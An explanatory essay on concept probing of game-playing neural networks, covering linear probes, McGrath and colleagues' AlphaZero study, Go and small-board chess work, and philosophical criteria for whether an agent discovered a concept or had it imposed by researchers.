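# Probing reinforcement learning agents for human concepts: discovery or imposition?

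## Agents, activations and concept probes

A concept probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a human concept from the internal state of a neural network. In chess, the concept might be whether a player's king is in check or how freely the pieces can move. The probe's inputs are the numbers that the network computes between receiving a position and outputting a move, and the network stays fixed while the probe learns. If the probe predicts the concept well on new positions, those numbers contain information about the concept in a form that a simple model can use.

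Many of the networks that researchers probe learned from human material. An image classifier trains on photographs that people took and sorted into categories they chose, so it is not very surprising to find human categories inside it. For this reason, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a chess program that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without human games. Their probes could predict many human chess concepts from its network. People have said, based on results like these, that an agent discovered a concept by itself, but this claim is hard to judge without knowing how the agent and the probe work.

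### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a system through the consequences of its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and an environment: the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent uses the response in its next choice. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the value of a state is the total reward to expect from there on if the agent keeps to its policy:

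V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Training adjusts the policy to increase this total. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In chess, the state is the position and an action is a legal move. The only reward arrives when the game ends, so training has to spread the credit for one result over all the moves that led to it.

A chess player also needs an opponent. In self-play the agent plays both sides, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) counts self-play among four techniques behind superhuman chess and Go programs, along with heuristic planning, adaptive sampling and deep reinforcement learning. Unlike the other three, self-play lets the program generate its own training examples.

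AlphaZero is the best-known case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it at the AI company DeepMind from a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The policy output p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value output v estimates the result of the game as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

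The search uses both outputs. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) breaks one round of the search into steps. The program follows a path down the tree of continuations it has already examined and adds a new position at the end. It then takes the network's value estimate for that position and passes it back up the path to update the average value of each move along the way. In choosing the path, AlphaZero favours moves with a high probability under p, a high average value and few visits so far. The policy output therefore steers the search towards plausible moves, and the value output means the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these rounds before each move. The moves' shares of the visits then formed a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program picked its move.

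At the end of the game the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce this loss, summed over positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term trains the value output towards the actual result, and the second trains the policy output towards the probabilities from the search. Because the search looks ahead, its choices tend to be a little better than the network's initial output, so the network learns from an improved version of its own play. The improved network then makes the next search better.

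Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero from random parameters for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, drawing on 44 million games of self-play. For chess, this took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after about four hours, and later played a 100-game match against it without a loss. In that match it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This suggests that much of AlphaZero's chess judgement is encoded in its network, which makes the network a natural place to look for concepts.

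DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, which its search needs to simulate moves and score finished games, and an input and output format that matches the grid of the board. It left out human games, opening books and the hand-written measures of king safety and pawn structure that Stockfish relied on.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A position enters the AlphaZero network as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Twelve mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand now. Most of the others do the same for the seven preceding positions, and a few record matters such as castling rights. The input then passes through a series of layers, 20 in the version that McGrath and colleagues studied. Each layer computes a correction to the previous layer's output, adds it to that output and replaces any negative result with zero. The policy and value outputs branch off after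 the last layer.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Each of the 20 layers has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, every chess position is a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. Training moves the points, and two positions that look alike on the board may end up far apart if they call for different moves.

Training changes the network's parameters, so the same position produces different activations early and late in training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. They probed the same layer at a series of checkpoints to track how well its activations predicted a concept as the agent went from random play to mastery.

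### Concepts as functions

"Concept" is a loose word, and the probing literature gives it a narrow meaning. For McGrath and colleagues a concept is any function, specified in advance by a person, that assigns a number to each input of the network. Their simplest example is the bishop pair. A bishop never leaves the colour of square it starts on, and players often value having one of each:

c(s) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

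Other concepts take a range of values, such as mobility, which measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The most ambitious concept in their set was the total evaluation that Stockfish 8 assigns to a position. They took many of their concepts from the components of that engine's evaluation function and wrote another 116, covering forks, pins, open files and features of the pawn structure. None of these definitions refers to AlphaZero, so c(s) depends only on the position and is the same at every layer and checkpoint.

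When nobody can write the function down, researchers can use examples instead. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers and defined a concept such as "striped" by collecting pictures of striped things and contrasting them with random pictures. Both methods produce a labelled set, in which each input has a concept value.

### The linear probe

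Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear classifiers they called "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits especially well because training a probe changes only the probe's own parameters and leaves the network unchanged.

Write x for the list of activations that a layer produces for a state. For a concept with a range of values, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

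g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

For a yes/no concept the probe passes the same sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that the output works as a probability:

g(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make its outputs match the labels. McGrath and colleagues minimised the following quantity over the N states used for training:

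(1/N) Σ (g(x) − c(s))² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The first term is the average squared error. The second is a regularisation term that penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe with 16,384 weights can fit chance patterns in its training states, and the penalty discourages this. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it drives many weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. Other training objectives are also common. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse a version for yes/no concepts that replaces the squared error with the log-likelihood and penalises squared weights, which shrinks them without setting them to zero.

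A probe's error on its own training states is a poor measure of how well it predicts new ones, so researchers hold some states back. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of chess games, and removed duplicates. For concepts with a range of values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions, used another 30,000 (the validation set) to help choose λ, and computed the final score on a further 30,000 (the test set).

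That score takes one of two forms. For concepts with a range of values it is r squared:

r² = 1 − Σ (c(s) − g(x))² / Σ (c(s) − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average concept value on the test set. The fraction compares the probe's squared error with the error of a lazy rule that gives the average every time. A perfect probe scores 1 and the lazy rule scores 0. A probe that does worse than the lazy rule falls below 0.

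Yes/no concepts need a precaution first. If only two positions in a hundred contain some feature, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. McGrath and colleagues therefore balanced these sets, with as many positive as negative examples, so that constant answers and coin flips are both right about half the time. They then rescaled the accuracy:

score = 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

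Guessing now earns 0 and perfection earns 1, while a probe with 75% of its answers right gets 0.5.

When a probe scores well on states outside its training set, the concept is decodable from that layer. A linear probe does little more than compute a weighted sum of activations, so its success also shows that the layer represents the concept in a form that such a sum can pick up. No layer can contain more information about the position than the input did, but it can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion, where the raw bytes of the image file and the picture on the screen may contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion in time only from the picture. McGrath and colleagues deliberately kept their probes simple because a more powerful probe might learn complicated relationships of its own.

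### A probe worked by hand

Suppose a layer had two activations instead of 16,384, and the concept were the bishop pair. The numbers below are invented. States A to D are for training, and E and F are for testing.

| State | Use | x₁ | x₂ | Bishop pair | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | training | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | training | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |
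| D | training | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| E | test | 5 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| F | test | 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

Neither activation is enough by itself. Going up the values of x₁ in the training states, the labels run no, yes, no, yes, and for x₂ they run yes, no, yes, no. To keep the arithmetic short, take the plain linear probe without the sigmoid or the regularisation term, and look for weights that fit all four training states exactly. A and B have the same label, and B exceeds A by 2 in both activations, so 2w₁ + 2w₂ must be 0 and w₂ = −w₁. State C then gives b = 0. State A gives 3w₁ − w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, and D fits as well. The finished probe is

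g(x) = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The probe has found that the bishop pair goes with the difference between the two activations. Their overall size is irrelevant to it.

With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, the two weights form an arrow, (0.5, −0.5), that points down and to the right. This arrow is the concept direction. A step along it (x₁ up by 1, x₂ down by 1) raises the probe's output by 1, and a step at right angles to it (both up by 1) changes nothing. The arrow is perpendicular to the line where the output equals 0.5, which separates the "yes" states from the "no" states. Kim and colleagues define their concept activation vector the same way, as the perpendicular to the boundary between examples with and without the concept. A quicker method, which Wenkmann and Garreau also discuss, subtracts the average activations of the examples without the concept from those of the examples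 with it. Here the averages are (4, 2) with the pair and (3, 3) without it, so the difference is (1, −1), which has the same direction as the arrow and twice its length.

With 0.5 as the cut-off, the probe classifies both test states, E and F, correctly, so its rescaled accuracy is 1. But its outputs miss the labels by 0.2 and 0.3, so the total squared error is 0.13, against 0.5 for the lazy rule, and r² is only 0.74. A sigmoid probe can use the same direction. With weights of 3 and −3 and b = −3, it outputs about 0.95 for A and B and about 0.05 for C and D. Each doubling of all three numbers would bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0, so with states this cleanly separated, only the regularisation term stops the weights from growing without limit.

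A probe of AlphaZero works in the same way with 16,384 weights, and McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate one for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. Each score depends on both the agent and the people who study it. Training by self-play, with no human games, shaped the activations. People defined the bishop pair, chose and labelled the positions, and had a computer fit the weights to the labels. A probe's success counts as a discovery if the agent came to represent the concept through its own training, and as an imposition if the success comes from the researchers' choices.

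## What probes found in AlphaZero and other game-playing agents

Researchers had found human concepts inside neural networks before anyone probed AlphaZero. Single units in an image classifier responded to mountain tops or snow, and some language models carried information about the grammar of a sentence. McGrath and colleagues gave two reasons why such findings might not hold more widely. The networks were trained on data that came from people, and none of them outperformed people, so they may have been easier to interpret. AlphaZero trained without human data and did outperform people, so they reasoned that if human concepts turned up there, they would probably turn up in other strong systems too.

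The probes examined AlphaZero's network alone, but AlphaZero is superhuman only when the network is combined with search. McGrath and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to study the intuitive side of its play rather than its calculation.

### The design of the AlphaZero study

Chess suited the project because programmers had already turned much of chess theory into code. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, counting separate versions for each side and for the middlegame and endgame. They chose this old version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. The team's own concepts were mostly narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether a pawn has no enemy pawns that could stop it.

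Some features are rare in human games, so the training sets for yes/no concepts ranged from 50,363 to 100,000 positions. The positions, labels and fitting method were the same at every checkpoint, so any change in a score between checkpoints had to come from AlphaZero's network.

McGrath and colleagues plotted the results for each concept on a grid of layers against training steps, which they call a what–when–where plot. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels.

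### When and where concepts became decodable

The hardest target was Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other judgements of a position. Early in training, probes could hardly predict it. Their accuracy began to improve after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, meaning that the probes' squared error was less than a quarter of the error from always guessing the average score. Accuracy changed little after 128,000 steps.

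Scores for many other concepts also stayed low until around 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, they rose through the early layers and levelled off, typically by layer 10. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing things not on their list of concepts.

The architecture helps to explain why concepts that involve attacks become decodable gradually over the layers. Each step of the network's computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal. Captures at close range can be decoded from early layers, and longer ones from later layers. One concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn, became more decodable all the way through the network. Detecting this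 requires working out the consequences of a move that nobody has played. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, rather than leaving all look-ahead to the search.

Some scores went down. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's measures of threats, material and imbalance were most decodable at an early layer and much less so later. Imbalance is a correction for particular combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for the bishop pair. The network may use this information in a further computation and then drop it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Chess writers had already argued from AlphaZero's games that it values pieces differently from Stockfish 8, and McGrath and colleagues took the decline for material as a sign of the same difference inside the network. These declines are some of the better evidence that the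 probes were measuring the agent, because a probe that succeeded only because of its own flexibility shouldn't do worse on a stronger network.

Other concepts never became decodable. The number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its only bishop had a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts made up a disproportionate share of the failures. AlphaZero may have little use for them, or the penalty on the probe's weights may have lowered their scores. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe may need to use more activations to track them, which the penalty discourages.

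The results for simple piece counts show how much the penalty can matter. Before the network was trained, a probe could predict either side's total material from any layer, including the input. The difference between the two totals became predictable only after training, especially in deeper layers. Yet this difference is an exact weighted sum of the input values, so a linear probe with no penalty could have computed it even before training. McGrath and colleagues interpret this to mean that the trained network stores the difference compactly enough for a probe that uses few activations to find it.

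### A second training run

A neural network starts from random parameters, so a concept might emerge in one training run by luck. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from a different random start and repeated the probing. The plots from the two runs were very consistent.

The agents' opening moves varied more between training runs than their decodable concepts did. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black can choose on the third move between the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight, and a pawn move to a6. Experts now regard them as about equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave almost as much to the pawn move. Separate runs therefore seem able to end up with much the same decodable concepts while favouring different moves. Because the concepts recurred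 across runs, luck is an unlikely explanation for them, but the recurrence can't rule out an effect of the architecture or the probing method, since the runs shared both.

### The positions with the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst mistakes made by the best probe for Stockfish's total score, the one at layer 10 after a million steps. They ranked the 30,000 test positions by squared error and kept those beyond the 99.95th percentile, which leaves about 15. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

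McGrath and colleagues proposed that the probe's errors came from a "difference of opinion" between AlphaZero, whose activations were the probe's inputs, and Stockfish, whose score was its target. The two programs search differently. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own, and White is about to recapture. White is a whole queen behind at that moment, so Stockfish's evaluation function gives White a terrible score. This doesn't weaken Stockfish's play, because its search follows an exchange to the end before it relies on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network needs to take the coming recapture into account.

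They reported that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they hadn't tuned the cut-off. But 12 positions are a small sample, and the explanation came after the result. A simpler explanation is that being able to take a queen usually goes with a very good position, so a linear probe that gives this ability a fixed positive weight will give too high a score to the unusual positions where the capture only restores the balance. If so, the activations still encode that the queen can be captured, but they needn't encode how the exchange will end.

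### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts

A concept can be decodable from a layer and have no connection to the agent's output. To look for a connection, McGrath and colleagues turned the prediction round. They left the activations aside and tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts themselves:

v̂(s) = tanh(w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the range of the value output. The weights, fitted separately for each checkpoint on 100,000 positions, show how closely the agent's evaluation followed each concept at that stage of training.

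In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two sides in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Chess books usually value these pieces at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to these values, although nobody had given AlphaZero any values for the pieces. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the weights themselves were close to the human values. The model also had only five weights and a constant, which gave it fewer ways to fit the data than a probe with thousands of weights.

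The second version used six of Stockfish's broader measures, scaled to make their weights comparable. In the journal version (*PNAS*, 2022), McGrath and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs. The weights for material and for space, which measures the safe squares available behind a side's lines, were the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility differed reliably from zero only after 8,000 steps. They grew substantially from 32,000 steps, when many of the probe scores were also rising. The weight for imbalance ended up at about zero, which fits the finding that probes could decode imbalance from early layers but not from the last one, where the value output branches off.

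AlphaZero's play changed over the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability the network gave to the four most popular human replies to the opening move 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reviewed games between successive checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought the network's grasp of material went from crude at 16,000 steps to solid at 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between the two. In his view, the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety.

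AlphaZero arrived at these openings differently from human players. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began with 1. e4, and they took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

### What McGrath and colleagues concluded

In both versions, McGrath and colleagues concluded that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's network after training, even though it had never seen a human game and its training objective did not reward human-like play. They argued that this widens the range of systems in which we should expect to find concepts that people can understand. They also found some interpretable patterns by applying matrix factorisation to the activations, a method that needs no human labels.

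"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" became a little more careful in its claims between its two versions. The 2021 version says that the network's representation can be used to "reliably reconstruct" many human concepts, while the 2022 version says that it can reconstruct them "at least in part". The paper also says that probing measures correlation, not causation, that no particular value of r² marks the point where a concept is present, and that a probe may detect something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself.

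They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from such a network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* takes up this question and reports teaching concepts from AlphaZero to four grandmasters. Other work stayed closer to the original design. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applies linear probes to an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The concepts describe the agent's own future, namely which squares it will step onto and which way it will push each box. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reuses Stockfish 8's concepts on Leela Chess Zero, another neural chess engine, but measures how much the moves favoured at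 each layer would raise or lower each concept's value instead of using probes.

### Go concepts from human comments

Engine code can supply labels for "in check" or "material", but many ideas that Go players use have no agreed definition. *Sente*, for example, means roughly having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments on games. The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer project that ran from 1994 to 2016, where players could submit games for review by someone with a higher rating. Tomlin and colleagues collected 9,524 of these games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments. They labelled each position by whether its comment contained each of the 30 most common Go terms, and did the same for 60 ordinary words as a comparison. They also labelled the board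 directly for four patterns that they could define by rules, such as a "wall", which they defined as a line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour.

They probed two networks. One had learned by imitation from 228,000 games and played at the level of a decent amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source reinforcement learning agent similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. This is useful here because it allows a comparison between an agent of AlphaZero's type and a network trained to copy moves.

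Tomlin and colleagues measured the probes' success by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher output to a randomly chosen position with the label than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For each word, they used the AUC from the layer where it was highest.

| Term in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
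|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | a repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture at once | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| sente | the initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than ordinary words, and did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy. Still, the average AUC for Go terms was only 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for the reinforcement network, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns defined by rules. Much of the gap is probably due to reviewers' comments, which often mention things that never happened in the game and leave out obvious threats because both players have already seen them. A few ordinary words also scored well. "Opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, probably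 because it tends to appear in comments about particular Go situations.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to decode from early layers and the Go terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues concluded that both networks encode Go concepts "nontrivially", and that the later layers contain high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments. They did not claim that either network uses the concepts to choose its moves.

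The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97 across words. If human concepts could enter a network only through human games, the reinforcement agent should have done much worse, but it did slightly better on most terms. Such close agreement between networks trained so differently may also mean that the scores largely reflect features of the board that any competent Go network, or perhaps any network, would pass along. We can't attribute the small advantage to reinforcement learning, because the two networks received the board in different formats, including different information about ko and about how close stones are to capture. Tomlin and colleagues pointed out that this could explain the gaps for words such as "ko" and "atari", and also mentioned playing strength as a possible cause.

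In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2, a network trained to predict the chess moves that people of a given rating would make. Maia-2 isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert, so the level of play can be changed on its own. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which it blundered at the lowest rating setting and found the best move at higher ones. In these positions it chose the best move 14% of the time when set to ratings below 1200, and 89% of the time between 1800 and 1999. Probes for 172 concepts were right about 96% of the time on average, and this hardly varied with the setting, so a high probe score can coexist with very poor moves.

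### Chess on small boards

Few research groups can afford to train AlphaZero. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, reduced the cost by using smaller versions of chess. They trained one agent on a 4-by-5 board and another on a 6-by-6 board, using self-play with a tree search as in AlphaZero. The first agent learned from 25,000 games and the second from 200,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

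They probed for four concepts: a material advantage, an available checkmate, being in check, and being able to capture the opponent's queen. There is no archive of human games on such boards, so they generated positions by playing checkpoints against one another, with some random moves mixed in. This let them make the labelled sets as large as they liked, and each had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples. People contributed less than in the AlphaZero study because they defined the concepts but didn't produce the positions.

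On the 4 by 5 board, material advantage became decodable first, followed by the queen threat after about 30 rounds of training and the checkmate threat after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggested that material is the first useful clue to the result because a beginner that moves almost at random wins more often with more pieces. Being in check was only weakly decodable throughout training. This surprised them, because a player in check has very few legal moves and the agent had to predict legal moves. They attributed the weak score to the small number of legal moves on such a board, and found that the 6 by 6 agent did develop the concept. Any human player would consider check a basic concept, but the 4 by 5 agent played close to perfectly even though the concept was hard to decode. It drew almost all its games, and a full search of the game showed that perfect play leads to a draw.

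Hammersborg and Strümke concluded that probing can reveal whether an agent has internalised the knowledge that human experts consider important, and recommended it for autonomous systems outside games. They added that detecting a concept is different from knowing how the agent uses it. In their 6 by 6 agent, material advantage and the checkmate threat were already decodable before training, when the network's parameters were still random. They attributed this to the network's larger size and to connections that carry the input forward from layer to layer. For these two concepts, we can infer little about what the agent learned from a high score at the end of training unless we subtract the untrained network's score.

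## What it would mean for an agent to have discovered a concept

A probe could decode material advantage from Hammersborg and Strümke's 6 by 6 agent while the network was still random. The agent hadn't learned anything at that point, so a good probe score isn't enough to show that an agent has discovered a concept.

An agent has discovered a concept only if it came to represent that concept through its own training, regardless of what researchers chose to look for. Imposition occurs when a probe succeeds because of the researchers' choices and not because the agent represents the concept. Imposition is a flaw in the evidence, so it can occur even when the agent has discovered the concept. For example, a chess agent might represent the bishop pair in a form that no linear probe can detect, while a poorly designed probe scores well on the same agent by detecting something else. Exposing that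 probe's flaw would remove the evidence for discovery, but it wouldn't show that the agent lacks the concept.

Some cases are neither discovery nor imposition. McGrath and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may have human concepts "imposed on them" by the categories that people train them to use. In that case the probe accurately detects a concept in the network, but the concept came from people, so it is clearer to call it inherited.

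A probe can also divide a real variable at a boundary that the system itself doesn't represent. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, discuss a case from neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to predict from a brain scan what a person is seeing. Sha and colleagues asked people to rate how similar various animals and objects looked, and compared the ratings with brain activity. The activity that matched the ratings varied mainly along a single dimension, from less animate to more animate, with no sharp division between animate and inanimate. A yes/no probe for "animate" would probably still do well on such activity.

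The same could happen in chess. Suppose an agent computes how much danger a king is in, on a continuous scale, and researchers label a king "unsafe" when Stockfish's score for king safety falls below some cut-off. The probe's direction may then pick out a variable that the agent computes, while the probe's constant b, which sets where "unsafe" begins, comes from the labels. If the agent's evaluation changes smoothly with the danger, even at the cut-off, then the agent has the variable but not the boundary, which people supplied.

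### Decodability, representation and understanding

Decodability is the weakest of the three. Whether a concept can be decoded from a layer depends on the type of probe and the labelled set, and successful decoding doesn't show how the information got into the layer or what happens to it afterwards.

In machine learning, people often call any list of activations a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts this with the stricter usage of philosophers of cognitive science, for whom a representation helps to explain what a system does, because without it the system would have failed at its task. Ritchie and colleagues similarly require an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*,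 turns this into a two-part test. Some part of the model must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions.

Understanding a concept requires more than discovering it. According to Freiesleben, someone who has learned a concept can tell fairly reliably what it applies to and can use it, and both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben also reports a proposal by the philosopher Florian Boge that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which act like concepts in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their connections to other concepts. An agent that represents king safety well enough for ordinary chess but would misjudge it after a small change to the rules has still discovered something, even if it doesn't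 understand king safety by these standards.

### Five conditions

Suppose a probe predicts a concept from a trained agent's activations. The conclusion that the agent discovered the concept depends on five conditions:

1. The fit is not chance. A probe with thousands of weights and few labelled positions can score well by luck.
2. The probe tracks the concept and not a correlate. A probe for "the queen is under attack" might really detect that the queen has left its starting square.
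3. Training put the information there. The input already shows where every piece stands, and a random network passes much of this on.
4. The result does not depend on having asked only human questions. Researchers who test only human concepts can find only human concepts.
5. The agent uses the concept. The information has to affect the agent's moves or evaluations.

Probing only for human concepts can miss what an agent knows and people don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) use H for what people know and M for what the machine knows, so M ∩ H is what both know and M − H is what only the machine knows. They call it a bias to analyse M through H, because this limits the findings to M ∩ H. A hundred successful probes for human concepts would show that M ∩ H contains at least a hundred concepts, but not how large M − H is. *Propositional Interpretability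 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly points out that standard probing of language models can't find propositions that nobody anticipated, because it needs a separately trained probe for each proposition.

This is a limited problem for a modest claim such as "AlphaZero represents king safety", but a much larger one for the claim that AlphaZero's chess knowledge consists mainly of human concepts. Even the modest claim requires comparing the human concept with others. Researchers can invent a foil concept, a function about as complex as the human one that no good player would need. If probes decode the foil equally well, their success with the human concept doesn't show that the agent has any special connection to it.

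### Whether the agent has to use the concept

On one view, a concept can be in an agent without affecting what it does. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong form of the assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Some neuroscientists hold a similar position. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, call a property explicitly represented if it can be read out from a linear combination of neurons' activities. The reasoning is that a linear classifier resembles what a downstream neuron can do with its inputs, so whatever the classifier can extract is also available to the brain. Ordinary speech gives this view some support too, since we say that a player who has learned to checkmate with a bishop and a knight still knows how, even if they never get the chance.

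Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, the brain area V5/MT+ specialises in visual motion, yet Seymour and colleagues reported a classification accuracy of 86% in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in V5/MT+.

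Part of this criticism doesn't carry over to AlphaZero. Brain scans average over many neurons, and some of the puzzling results may come from biases in such coarse measurements, whereas a probe of AlphaZero reads the exact numbers that the next layer receives. But those numbers may include information the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never accesses. A probe can also combine information that the next layer can't, because it weighs activations from all 64 squares at once, while the next layer combines only nearby squares.

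Harding offers a way to make the dispute testable, using three criteria that she calls information, use and misrepresentation. She writes about language models, but the criteria apply to any network that we can divide into the layers before and after some set of activations.

The information criterion requires activations x to carry information about a concept c. The usual measure is

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x)

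where H(c) is our uncertainty about the concept and H(c | x) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(c | x), so H(c) minus the loss is a minimum for the information. For a balanced yes/no concept, H(c) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the concept.

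To test whether a system uses its information about a concept, Harding proposes altering the activations so that every successful probe for the concept becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the system's output gets worse, the system was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers read the concept, so the change has to affect every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Such a probe can compute only what those layers could, so if they were linear, only linear probes would count.

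The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can be wrong about the concept. Suppose an agent leaves its queen where the opponent can take it, and probes read the activations as "queen not under attack". If shifting the activations until the probes give the right answer makes the agent save its queen, misrepresentation explains the mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but leaves out misrepresentation and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes it less general. For a claim of discovery, misrepresentation may be most valuable as evidence of use, because it would be hard to explain why correcting the concept corrects the move if the agent wasn't using it.

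These tests are difficult because chess concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned against its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so researchers can't change only one aspect of the position. They can instead alter the activations directly, but this may produce a combination of activations that no real position would.

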